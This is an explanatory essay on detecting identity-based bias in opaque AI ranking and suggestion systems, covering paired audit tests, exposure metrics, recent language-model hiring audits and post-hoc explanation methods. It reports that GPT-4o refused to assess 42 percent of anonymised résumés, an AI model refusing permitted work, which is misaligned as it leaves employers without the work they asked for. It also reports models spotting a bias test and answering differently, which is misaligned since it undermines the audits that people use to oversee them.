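# Can users detect identity-based bias in AI systems they cannot inspect?

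## What users of ranking and suggestion systems can and cannot see

Ranking systems order or score people, pages or other items. Suggestion systems propose words, queries or decisions, which a user then accepts or ignores. Employers use ranking systems to sort job applications, courts in the United States use them to score defendants, and search engines and social media companies run systems of both kinds. Users of most of these systems, such as recruiters and searchers, can see the output but cannot examine how the software produced it. Some outputs may differ by race, gender or another identity, and it is not obvious how anyone outside the company would find out.

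For *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content through Human Assessment*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) collected Spanish-language completions to study how readers judge them. Google's search box completed "el hombre necesita" ("men need") with "tener relaciones sexuales" ("to have sexual relations"). The researchers also report that, until recently, typing the Spanish for "things that start with U" brought up "una mujer" ("a woman").

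A person who types "men need" into Google sees only a handful of completions. The search box does not show which other completions Google considered and dropped, what information it used to choose, how much each piece of information counted, or what the same words produced for somebody else. The person also does not see whether "women need" would bring up anything comparable, unless they think to type it.

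### How the list comes about

Google's help page outlines the process. Candidate predictions are mostly other people's real searches, with some words and phrases drawn from patterns across the web. The software looks for common queries that match what the user has typed, and also uses the language, the location, rising interest in a topic and the user's past searches. Automated filters try to block predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and enforcement teams remove violations that the filters miss.

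In a longer post, Google gives the example of "driving test", which produces different completions in California and Ontario. Google also warns against treating the list of completions as a popularity ranking, because a trending query can displace a more common one. It adds that similar-looking topics will not always get similar predictions.

If "men need" and "women need" bring up different suggestions, Google can answer that people search for different things, and a user who suspects bias has no query data with which to check. The filters also make the suggestions harder to interpret. When a list contains no insults, the user cannot tell whether few people search for them or a filter removed them. The user also cannot tell whether the completion about sexual relations broke no rule or the filter missed it.

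Systems that rank job applicants, search results and social media posts work in roughly the same way. They gather candidates, score them, filter some out and put the rest in order. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a fact about the candidate and each w is the weight the software gives that fact. For example, a hypothetical screening program might add two points for each year of experience and subtract one for each year out of work. An applicant with eight years of experience and a three-year gap would score 16 − 3 = 13 and rank below an applicant with seven years and no gap, who would score 14. The recruiter would see the two names in order, perhaps with their scores.

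In a learned model, a training procedure sets the weights rather than a person. It adjusts them until the outputs match past examples, such as which applicants earlier recruiters invited to interview. Any preference in those examples can pass into the weights without anyone intending it.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), sociologist Jenna Burrell gives three reasons why people cannot see how such systems work. The first is secrecy. A company or state may hide the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is that most people could not read the code if they had it. The third is the complexity of learned models. When a model has enough inputs and weights, even the engineers who trained it may be unable to understand it, because its calculations do not correspond to steps of human reasoning.

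How much an explanation helps depends on whether the obstacle is lack of technical knowledge, secrecy or complexity. It can do a good deal about lack of technical knowledge, since people can follow Google's help page without knowing how to program. It reduces secrecy only as far as the system's owner is willing to disclose information, and the same help page lists the signals but not their weights. Complexity is the hardest to overcome. An explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out most of what a large model computes, so it can only approximate the model, and the reader needs some way of knowing how good the approximation is.

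A system can be opaque in one of these ways and not the others. COMPAS, a program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates the chance that someone will be arrested again. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out that COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated. Going by its documentation, people could understand the model if its owner published it.

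### Knowing that there is a ranking

All of this assumes that users know a system is selecting what they see. A decade ago many did not. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each one to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 percent) did not know that Facebook left stories out, and they attributed missing posts to their own fast scrolling or infrequent visits. When a tool showed them the hidden posts, some found that they had misjudged their friends. One had taken a friend's silence as a sign that they were not close.

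The sample was small and not random, so the percentage is a poor guide to Facebook users as a whole. Of the other 15 participants, who knew about the filtering, twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more than others, seven had reasoned that so many friends must produce more material than a feed could show, and three had heard about it from other people or the news (some gave more than one route). Years of membership, number of friends and the share of stories hidden made no noticeable difference to awareness, so long exposure to the output was not enough to reveal the filter. Frequent use, posting and changing the feed's settings did go with awareness, though the causation could run either way, since people who know about a filter have a reason to adjust it.

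Most users now know that algorithms select what they see. In the *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, 85 percent of internet users said they knew that apps and sites use algorithms to tailor what they see, up from 81 percent a year earlier. Knowing this is different from understanding how posts are selected. Fortune (2018) reported a Pew survey in which 53 percent of adult American Facebook users said they did not understand well why some posts appear in their feed and others do not.

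Users can know that search results are ranked and still misread them. Ofcom showed people a page of Google results for "walking boots" with four links at the top marked "sponsored" and asked why those links were there. Only 51 percent of search engine users answered that payment was the sole reason. Ofcom also found that 27 percent thought a website's place in the results meant it was accurate and unbiased, up from 20 percent in 2018. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), users' behaviour favours higher-ranked posts even when they may not consciously recognise rank as an influence.

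Users commonly suspect these systems of bias. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026) cites several studies in which social media users found the algorithms discriminatory and unpredictable, despite working hard to develop theories of how they operate. Users who see only their own feeds have difficulty confirming such theories.

### Bias, proxies and injustice

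Identity-based bias is a systematic difference in outputs tied to race, gender, religion, age or a similar attribute. Lawyers call such an attribute protected if the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. The bias is direct when the system uses the attribute itself, and works through a proxy when the system uses another feature correlated with the attribute, such as attendance at a women's college.

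The invented screening program does not use gender. But if the women in the pool have spent more years out of work, say because more of them have looked after children, the penalty for gaps lowers their ranking on average. A cruder program might ignore gaps and take three points off every woman. If the applicant with the three-year gap is a woman and her rival is a man, this program also gives her 13 and him 14. The recruiter sees the same scores and ranking whether the program uses a proxy or penalizes women directly. To tell the programs apart, the recruiter would need another applicant, such as a man with a three-year gap, who would lose three points under the gap penalty and none under the penalty for women.

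Finding either kind of bias does not settle whether the program treats anyone unjustly. Calling a statistical disparity unjust means judging that it lacks a good enough reason, given its effects on people. Google completes "driving test" with "centre" for Canadians and "center" for Americans, which harms nobody. The gap penalty is a harder case. An employer might say that recent practice matters for the job, while a critic might say that the penalty punishes women for doing unpaid care. Deciding between them requires facts about the job that a ranking does not contain. Equal numbers would not settle the question either, since a program could select as many women as men and still use a worse measure to choose among the women.

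### Readable models and explained black boxes

One solution is to avoid black-box models. Rudin's main example is a model of a few lines that the CORELS learning algorithm produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, yet the two models had similar error rates on data from the same county.

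More often, developers keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterwards, typically by a separate and simpler model. Rudin thinks this is a mistake in high-stakes decisions. If the explanation always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. Because it doesn't, it must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, users cannot tell whether their own case is in the other 10 percent.

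Rudin also objects that an explanation model can reproduce a black box's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model made an indirect correlation with race look like direct dependence on it.

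Clerks can also make mistakes when entering the 130 inputs. If they mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). A defendant who cannot follow the system's calculation has little chance of spotting which mistake mattered.

A readable model shortens some of these disputes because anyone can see, for example, that the CORELS rules use sex, and can argue about whether they should. But reading the rules does not reveal proxy effects. Criminal history correlates with race in all the data sets that Rudin describes, and someone has to run the rules on real records to measure how much this shifts predictions for Black defendants.

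Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and led to significant improvements. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

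Her case is strong for risk scores built from a table, but weaker for software that reads the free text of a CV or suggests the next phrase, because much of that software now consists of language models with billions of weights, which no short list of rules can replace. The stakes also matter. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising and handwriting recognition, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive may be unacceptable. Most search suggestions are low-stakes, while ranking job applicants is high-stakes.

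### One output at a time

The central difficulty, even for a user who understands the software in general, is that bias is a difference between outputs and a user usually sees only one. To find out whether identity affected an applicant's output, someone has to compare it with the output for a person with the same qualifications and a different identity. The applicant sees at most their own output, and often just a rejection email.

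A recruiter sees many applicants at once, but those applicants differ in their qualifications as well as their identities. The same top-twenty list with four women on it could suggest bias against women if half of an evenly qualified pool were women, or bias in their favor if only four of two hundred applicants were women.

Bias is easier to detect in the search box, because a reader can recognise a stereotype in a single completion and can type "women need" right afterwards to compare. But the comparison covers only one account, place and day, and Google's predictions vary with all three.

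Defenders of automated decisions fairly point out that human decisions are opaque too. A recruiter who passes over an application cannot say exactly how much each factor counted, and may sincerely give a reason that played no part. In Germany, Schneider, Yemane and Weinmann (2014) found that candidates with Turkish names had to send about 50 percent more applications for car mechatronics work than candidates with German names to be invited to an interview, a disparity that no single rejection letter could have shown. Software is in one respect easier to test than a recruiter, because an investigator can submit the same CV under two names (a paired test), repeat this hundreds of times, and count the results without understanding the model. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) took a related approach to Reddit's r/popular feed, measuring from outside how commenting rate and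 undesirable activity affected a post's rank.

The reply is largely right about whether a bias exists, and Rudin's objections to explanations do not apply to it. It is less useful to a recruiter looking at a single list, who has neither the time nor the access to run hundreds of tests, and even less useful to the applicant. A test also finds only the biases its design can detect. Swapping a woman's name for a man's on an otherwise identical CV would expose the program that takes three points off every woman, but not the program that penalises gaps, which would give both versions the same score.

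## How to test from outside whether outputs differ by identity

Paired tests of software grew out of experiments on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Half the résumés had a very White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and half had a very African American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. About 10 percent of the résumés with White-sounding names led to a callback, compared with 6.7 percent of the others. Because they assigned the names at random, better qualifications could not explain the gap.

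Employers called nobody back for 82.5 percent of the advertisements. They favoured the White names for nearly 9 percent and the African American names for 3.7 percent. An applicant with an African American name who heard nothing had the same result as about nine in ten applicants with White names.

### Making the pairs

Testers can run a stricter version of the experiment on software, because they can submit the same résumé under both names, which a human employer would notice. The tester first chooses which decision to study. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked several older language models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, three questions about the same résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across the models, women were about 14 percent more likely than men to get the job, yet all but two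 models suggested lower pay for them. The pay gap was small, under 3 cents on the dollar when the researchers pooled the industries, but a test of the hiring question alone would have missed it.

The tester then chooses an identity cue, which might be a name, a pronoun, a women's college or a hobby. Names are the usual choice. Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates for names far more common in one group than the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records but not to the people they asked. Using several names per group prevents one odd name from producing the result. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used twelve male and twelve female Japanese first names, all with the surname Sato.

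The tester then submits both versions in separate sessions, so that the first answer cannot influence the second. If the system compares candidates side by side, the tester has to run each comparison in both orders. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five language models ranked four candidates at a time, and the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That was larger than any demographic effect the study measured on the rankings, though not by a statistically clear margin. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so it is worth submitting some identical pairs to see how often the answer changes anyway.

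### Counting the flips

Suppose the tester submits 1,000 pairs of CVs and the system answers yes or no to each CV. In 910 pairs, both versions get the same answer. In 60 pairs only the version from group A gets a yes, and in 30 only the version from group B does. Group A's acceptance rate is therefore 3 percentage points higher than group B's, because (60 − 30)/1,000 = 0.03.

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a lopsided split. It uses only the 90 pairs that flipped. If identity made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 45 would favour each group. The standard deviation of 90 coin tosses is √90/2, or about 4.7, so 60 is a little over three standard deviations above 45. With b flips one way and c the other, the formula is

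z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 30/√90 ≈ 3.2.

Chance alone produces a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5 percent of tests, and a z this large in fewer than 1 in 600.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on a much larger scale, with 24,024 pairs for each of 14 language models. GPT-3.5's answer was yes for only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, with z above 13. The researchers drew four pairs from each job posting, and pairs that share a posting are not fully independent, so they also resampled whole postings to check their margins of error and reached the same conclusion.

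Twenty of the invented pairs are too few to reveal the bias, however attentive the user is. At 90 flips per thousand, the user would expect 1.8 flips and have a 15 percent chance of seeing none. Two flips that both favoured group A would prove little, since two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time. Even if they all went the same way, it would take at least six flips to fall below the usual 5 percent threshold. At these flip rates, the tester needs nearly 400 pairs before z can be expected to reach 1.96, and about 800 to detect the bias four times out of five.

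The net gap can also be much smaller than the share of pairs in which the answer differs. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black-sounding names by 3 points, but its answer differed between the two names in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. Most of those differences cancelled out in the average, but a name could still tip the decision for an individual applicant.

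### Measuring a ranking

A ranking has no yes or no to flip, though a tester can create one by recording whether each applicant made the top ten. That throws away the difference between first place and tenth, which matters because people look mostly at the top. Researchers therefore give each position a weight, called its exposure, to represent the share of users who look at it. One common weight, which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes, is 1/log₂(1 + rank). A group's exposure is the average over its members. Here is an invented ranking of five men and five women:

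| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | man | man | woman | man | man | woman | man | woman | woman | woman |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The men's average exposure is 0.56 and the women's is 0.35, a ratio of 0.63, where 1 means equal exposure. The men may have had better CVs, so this gap alone doesn't show bias. To check, the tester puts women's names on the men's CVs and men's names on the women's, then reruns the ranking. If the software ignores names, every CV keeps its place, and the women's names now average 0.56. If the men's names still average 0.56, the names determined the order.

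One list is not enough here either. Even a ranking that alternates man, woman, man, woman gives the men 0.50 and the women 0.40, only because a man comes first. A tester has to average over many lists in which neither group starts with an advantage.

Choosing the weights also requires judgement. If the recruiter interviews only the top three, then only two of the five men and one of the five women get exposure that counts, and the ratio falls to 0.5. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) reports that researchers have not agreed on a definition of exposure, and that some measures account for a candidate's merit while others deliberately leave it out. The reason to look at more than merit is that a ranking can turn tiny differences in merit into large differences in attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate this with three men who are each very slightly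 more relevant to a job than three women, and so take the first three places. With the logarithmic weight, the men's average exposure is 0.71, against 0.39 for the women.

### Testing a suggestion system

To test a search box's autocomplete, the tester writes many matched pairs of prompts, such as "men need" and "women need". The same kind of account should submit them all from the same place on the same day, so that only the wording differs. Before collecting any completions, the tester writes down what will count as a stereotype. Two people then classify the completions separately, with the words "men" and "women" blanked out.

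The arithmetic is then the same as for job applications. If 24 out of 300 matched prompts produce a stereotype only in the women's version and 9 only in the men's, z is 15/√33, or about 2.6. The classification is the weak point. Stereotypes about men and women don't correspond one to one, so using a list with more entries about women will tend to turn up more stereotypes about women. Some completions also reveal the group even when the word naming it is blanked out.

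Comparing averages is not enough for longer text. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries while varying the race and gender that the names signalled. The factual content stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording shifted subtly with the name, mostly where the language was unusually warm or cool. In a simulated hiring process, the summaries made outcomes less stable in both directions rather than worse for one group. McNemar's test would miss this pattern because it measures the imbalance between the two directions, and here the flipped decisions roughly cancel out.

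### What the 2026 hiring audits found

Most of the recent audits find that language models slightly favour women and Black applicants, the reverse of the racial gap among Boston and Chicago employers. Gao and colleagues gave models real US job postings and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. It was also the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.9 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The researchers describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only model in their older generation.

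Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the cause in alignment training, in which developers train a model on curated examples to follow human norms and preferences. They had each of 29 models make 70,800 choices between two candidates, across 177 occupations. The résumés stated gender, race and disability outright, and the candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each attribute. Models that had gone through alignment training chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, which means a woman would win about 53 times in 100 against an equally qualified man. They chose Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than non-disabled ones.

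Human employers behaved differently in a review of 169 field experiments that Wang and colleagues compare with their own results. In those experiments, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41 percent fewer and women 4 percent more.

To isolate the effect of alignment training, they compared ten models with their own pre-alignment versions. After training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large, and the penalty for disability was about two and a half times as large. But the pre-alignment versions barely responded to qualifications either, so they were choosing almost at random, and training also multiplied the weight on each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, then, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by between a tenth and a half, and the disability penalty shrank.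 Training did make identity matter more to who gets picked, but much of the increase came from the models starting to respond to the résumé at all.

The researchers suggest that disability fares worst because it is underrepresented in the training data. Olmo 3 is the only model family they studied whose data is fully public. In its safety training examples, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34 percent rarer than similar content about gender and 40 percent rarer than similar content about race. This fits the pattern, but evidence from one model family is not enough to establish the cause.

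In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate fictional applicants for a loan, a job and a flat on a scale from 0 to 100. In hiring, women scored 0.37 points higher than men, Black applicants 1.14 points higher than White ones, and people with degrees 2.13 points higher than people without. Black women with degrees scored 3.66 points higher than White men without them. This is almost exactly the sum of the three separate effects, so there is little sign of an extra penalty for the combination. More than half of the gap comes from the degree, which an employer might legitimately value.

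Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference in the same direction as in the other audits but too small to be significant after correction. Their yes-or-no hiring test put the racial gap at no more than half a point either way, less than Gao and colleagues report for seven of the later models. Any racial gap produced by names in recent models is therefore small across the audits, but their findings conflict on whether one exists.

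### Cues that survive without a name

In their Japanese study, Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether employers could solve the problem by deleting names, using five models and 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, but deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap. However, GPT-4o refused to assess 42 percent of the anonymised applications.

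Real résumés contain other clues to identity. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these clues in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote one plain résumé, without a name, for each of 100 local jobs. They then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Malay version might mention mosque volunteering, and a man's version might mention building computers. In one test, 18 models compared each version with the plain résumé, in both orders. In another, the models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for the job.

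Chinese men ranked highest most often in both tests, with Caucasian applicants also near the top and Indian and Malay applicants near the bottom. When the models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. The differences were moderate. In the head-to-head test, the best and worst groups' win rates were on average 6.5 percentage points apart. Asking the models for a short reason before the verdict raised the average gap to 7.2 points, though it shrank for some models and grew for others.

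The models could also identify the groups. Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity almost perfectly from the full set of clues, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed languages from the set. Activities and hobbies were the main clues to gender.

Some of these clues could be relevant to the job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, might suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also tested résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and all four models they tried chose the Chinese-associated résumé most often. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might treat Mandarin as useful with customers or colleagues. The test therefore shows that the stated language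 affects the outcome, but not whether the model is responding to ethnicity or to a skill.

### Why the favoured group changes

Models favoured women in the Japan study and men in the Singapore study, but the difference may have nothing to do with the country, because the studies also used different cues and tasks, and mostly different models. To learn which of these matters, researchers have to change one at a time.

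The result depends on which model is tested. Gao and colleagues gave each model the same postings, names and instructions, and found gaps ranging from a 2-point advantage for White names to a 3-point advantage for Black names.

The result of a test also depends on the cue used to signal identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The study signalled the user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations or an outright statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers. With the same cue, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. For the same group under different cues, the correlation was only 0.66. In legal advice, GPT-5.2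 appeared to favour Black users under some cues and White users under others. This is partly because cues carry more than identity. Dialect, for instance, changes the wording of the whole question. A gap measured with names is therefore a poor guide to how the same model treats people who write in African American English.

The evidence on whether a prompt's wording affects bias is mixed. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor wording changes reversed the direction of a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran rewrote their hiring instructions in two ways and found no effect. The rest of the prompt may matter more than the instructions, since *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the style of language in the job advertisement can trigger bias.

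### How a test goes wrong

A cue can signal class or prestige along with identity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that a name rarely indicates only one attribute, because it can mix ancestry or class with wider cultural associations. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class explained their results by comparing callback rates for each name with the education of mothers who had chosen it. They found little relationship, which counts against that explanation in their study. Colleges are harder to handle. If a tester replaces a famous mixed university with an obscure women's college, a lower score could reflect either gender or prestige. The two colleges need similar standing, and using several such pairs is safer.

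The prompt may also look like a test. Chupilkin's prompts described applicants in terms such as "young Black woman", which few real loan applications would do. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names of different races and later asked what the request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test about 89 percent of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equal every time. Identical applications gave them nothing to rank by, and they tied just as consistently when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden preference. When the researchers mixed the names into applications of varying quality, only 2 percent of the models' unprompted answers mentioned a bias test, and the ties disappeared. Realistic detail also matters for testing remedies. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions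 were brittle in more realistic hiring prompts.

Testers who make many comparisons are likely to find some apparent bias by chance. Twenty independent tests of a fair system have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one result below the 5 percent significance threshold. Chupilkin ran 270 tests on individual models without correcting for this, and 154 were significant. Chance would account for only about 13 or 14, so most of the differences are probably real, but nobody can tell which of the 154 are false alarms. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. When Gao and colleagues did this for their 14 models, two of the nine advantages for Black names lost significance. The problem grows when software searches for biases that no one thought to test, because it may try hundreds of cues.

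A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test by planting disparities of known size in the data. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Their result is therefore good evidence against large biases in rankings, but weaker evidence against small ones.

The researchers also caught a mistake in one of their own checks. Rewording the instructions seemed to shift the racial gap by 0.32 points because the Black and White names had ended up on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the shift was 0.01 points.

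Finally, the model may change after the test. Among OpenAI's models, Gao and colleagues found a 2.1-point advantage for White names in GPT-3.5, a 0.6-point advantage for Black names in GPT-4o mini and no clear gap in GPT-5.4 mini. An employer who adjusted for the bias in GPT-3.5 and then switched to GPT-4o mini would have been correcting in the wrong direction. Hiring software can also change without a change to the underlying model, if the vendor rewrites the instructions or adds a filter. Testers therefore need to record the model version, the exact prompt and the date, and to repeat the test after each update. Vendors do not always announce updates, so outsiders may not know when to retest.

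## Computed explanations and what they miss

An applicant who cannot run hundreds of paired tests may instead receive an explanation of a single decision. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are three ways to compute one from the model's inputs and outputs, without examining its inner workings. Each provides different information about the decision, but none shows whether the model treats women and men alike.

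### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one input. Suppose a screening program gives 40 points out of 100 to a CV that mentions "the women's chess club". LIME makes thousands of copies of the CV with random words missing, and the program scores every copy. Copies with fewer words missing count for more, and a copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where the analyst chooses σ. LIME then selects a few words and fits a weighted sum to the scores. If copies without "women's" score about 6 points higher than similar copies with it, the word gets a coefficient of about −6.

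The weights show which words raise or lower the score in CVs very similar to this one, but they may not hold for a CV that differs more. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no weighted sum will be faithful if the model behaves irregularly even close to the original input, though the software can estimate and report how good the fit is. LIME can also assign weights only to the pieces it removes. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain. A program that responds to the dialect of a whole CV would pose a similar problem for a list of words.

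### SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between one output and the average output among the inputs. The invented program adds two points for each year of experience and subtracts one for each year out of work, so the applicant with eight years of experience and a three-year gap scored 13. If the average applicant has six years of experience and a one-year gap, the average score is 11. SHAP attributes 2 × (8 − 6) = +4 to experience and −1 × (3 − 1) = −2 to the gap, which add up to the difference of +2.

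Most models are not simple sums, and a feature's contribution then depends on which other features are already known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, dealt with this by borrowing the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

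Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one feature, and 1/3 for the set with both other features.

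Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating them exactly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A model with 130 features, about as many as COMPAS has, would require evaluating more than 10³⁸ sets of other features for each feature, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses a shortcut for the type of model.

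### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. To find such a change, software searches for an input x′ that minimises

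λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The explanation depends on how the software measures distance. Suppose the firm interviews anyone who scores at least 14. The applicant with 13 points would have got an interview if their gap had been two years instead of three, or if they had eight and a half years of experience instead of eight. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies. If experience typically varies by three years and gaps by one, the extra experience is a distance of 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 and the shorter gap is a distance of 1. The software would report the smaller change, which is experience, and the applicant would not learn that the program penalises gaps.

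A counterfactual can still expose bias. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For the Black students in their examples, the changes included becoming white, which showed that race affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for the white students came from the same network but did not change race, so a counterfactual that does not mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to uncover systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

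### One proxy, two correct answers

SHAP can give two different answers about the same decision, even when the software makes no errors. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women, all the women attended women's colleges and none of the men did. The firm's program takes gender and college as inputs, each coded 1 for women and 0 for men. It ignores gender and gives a penalty of 1 to anyone from a women's college. The average penalty is 0.5 and a woman's penalty is 1, so SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.5 between college and gender. One version of SHAP attributes all of it to college, because changing gender alone never changes the penalty. Another attributes 0.25 to each, because either input is enough to predict the penalty among these applicants. The arithmetic comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

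The answer depends on what the software does about features that are supposed to be unknown. The interventional version fills them in with values from the whole pool of applicants. The conditional version uses only applicants who match on the features already known. The expected penalty for a woman is then:

| Known about her | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| College only | 1 | 1 |
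| Gender only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when gender alone is known. The interventional version pairs her gender with colleges from the whole pool, half of which are women's colleges, so the expected penalty is 0.5. The conditional version draws colleges only from other women, who all attended women's colleges, so the expected penalty is 1.

With two features, SHAP averages how much a feature changes the model's output when it is added first and when it is added second. In the interventional version, college gets ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 and gender gets ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0. In the conditional version, each gets ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25.

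Both are correct. The interventional numbers measure what would happen if someone changed one input to the program and left the other alone. Changing the gender field would not change the output. The conditional numbers measure how much each fact helps to predict the penalty, and knowing that an applicant is a woman is enough to predict it perfectly.

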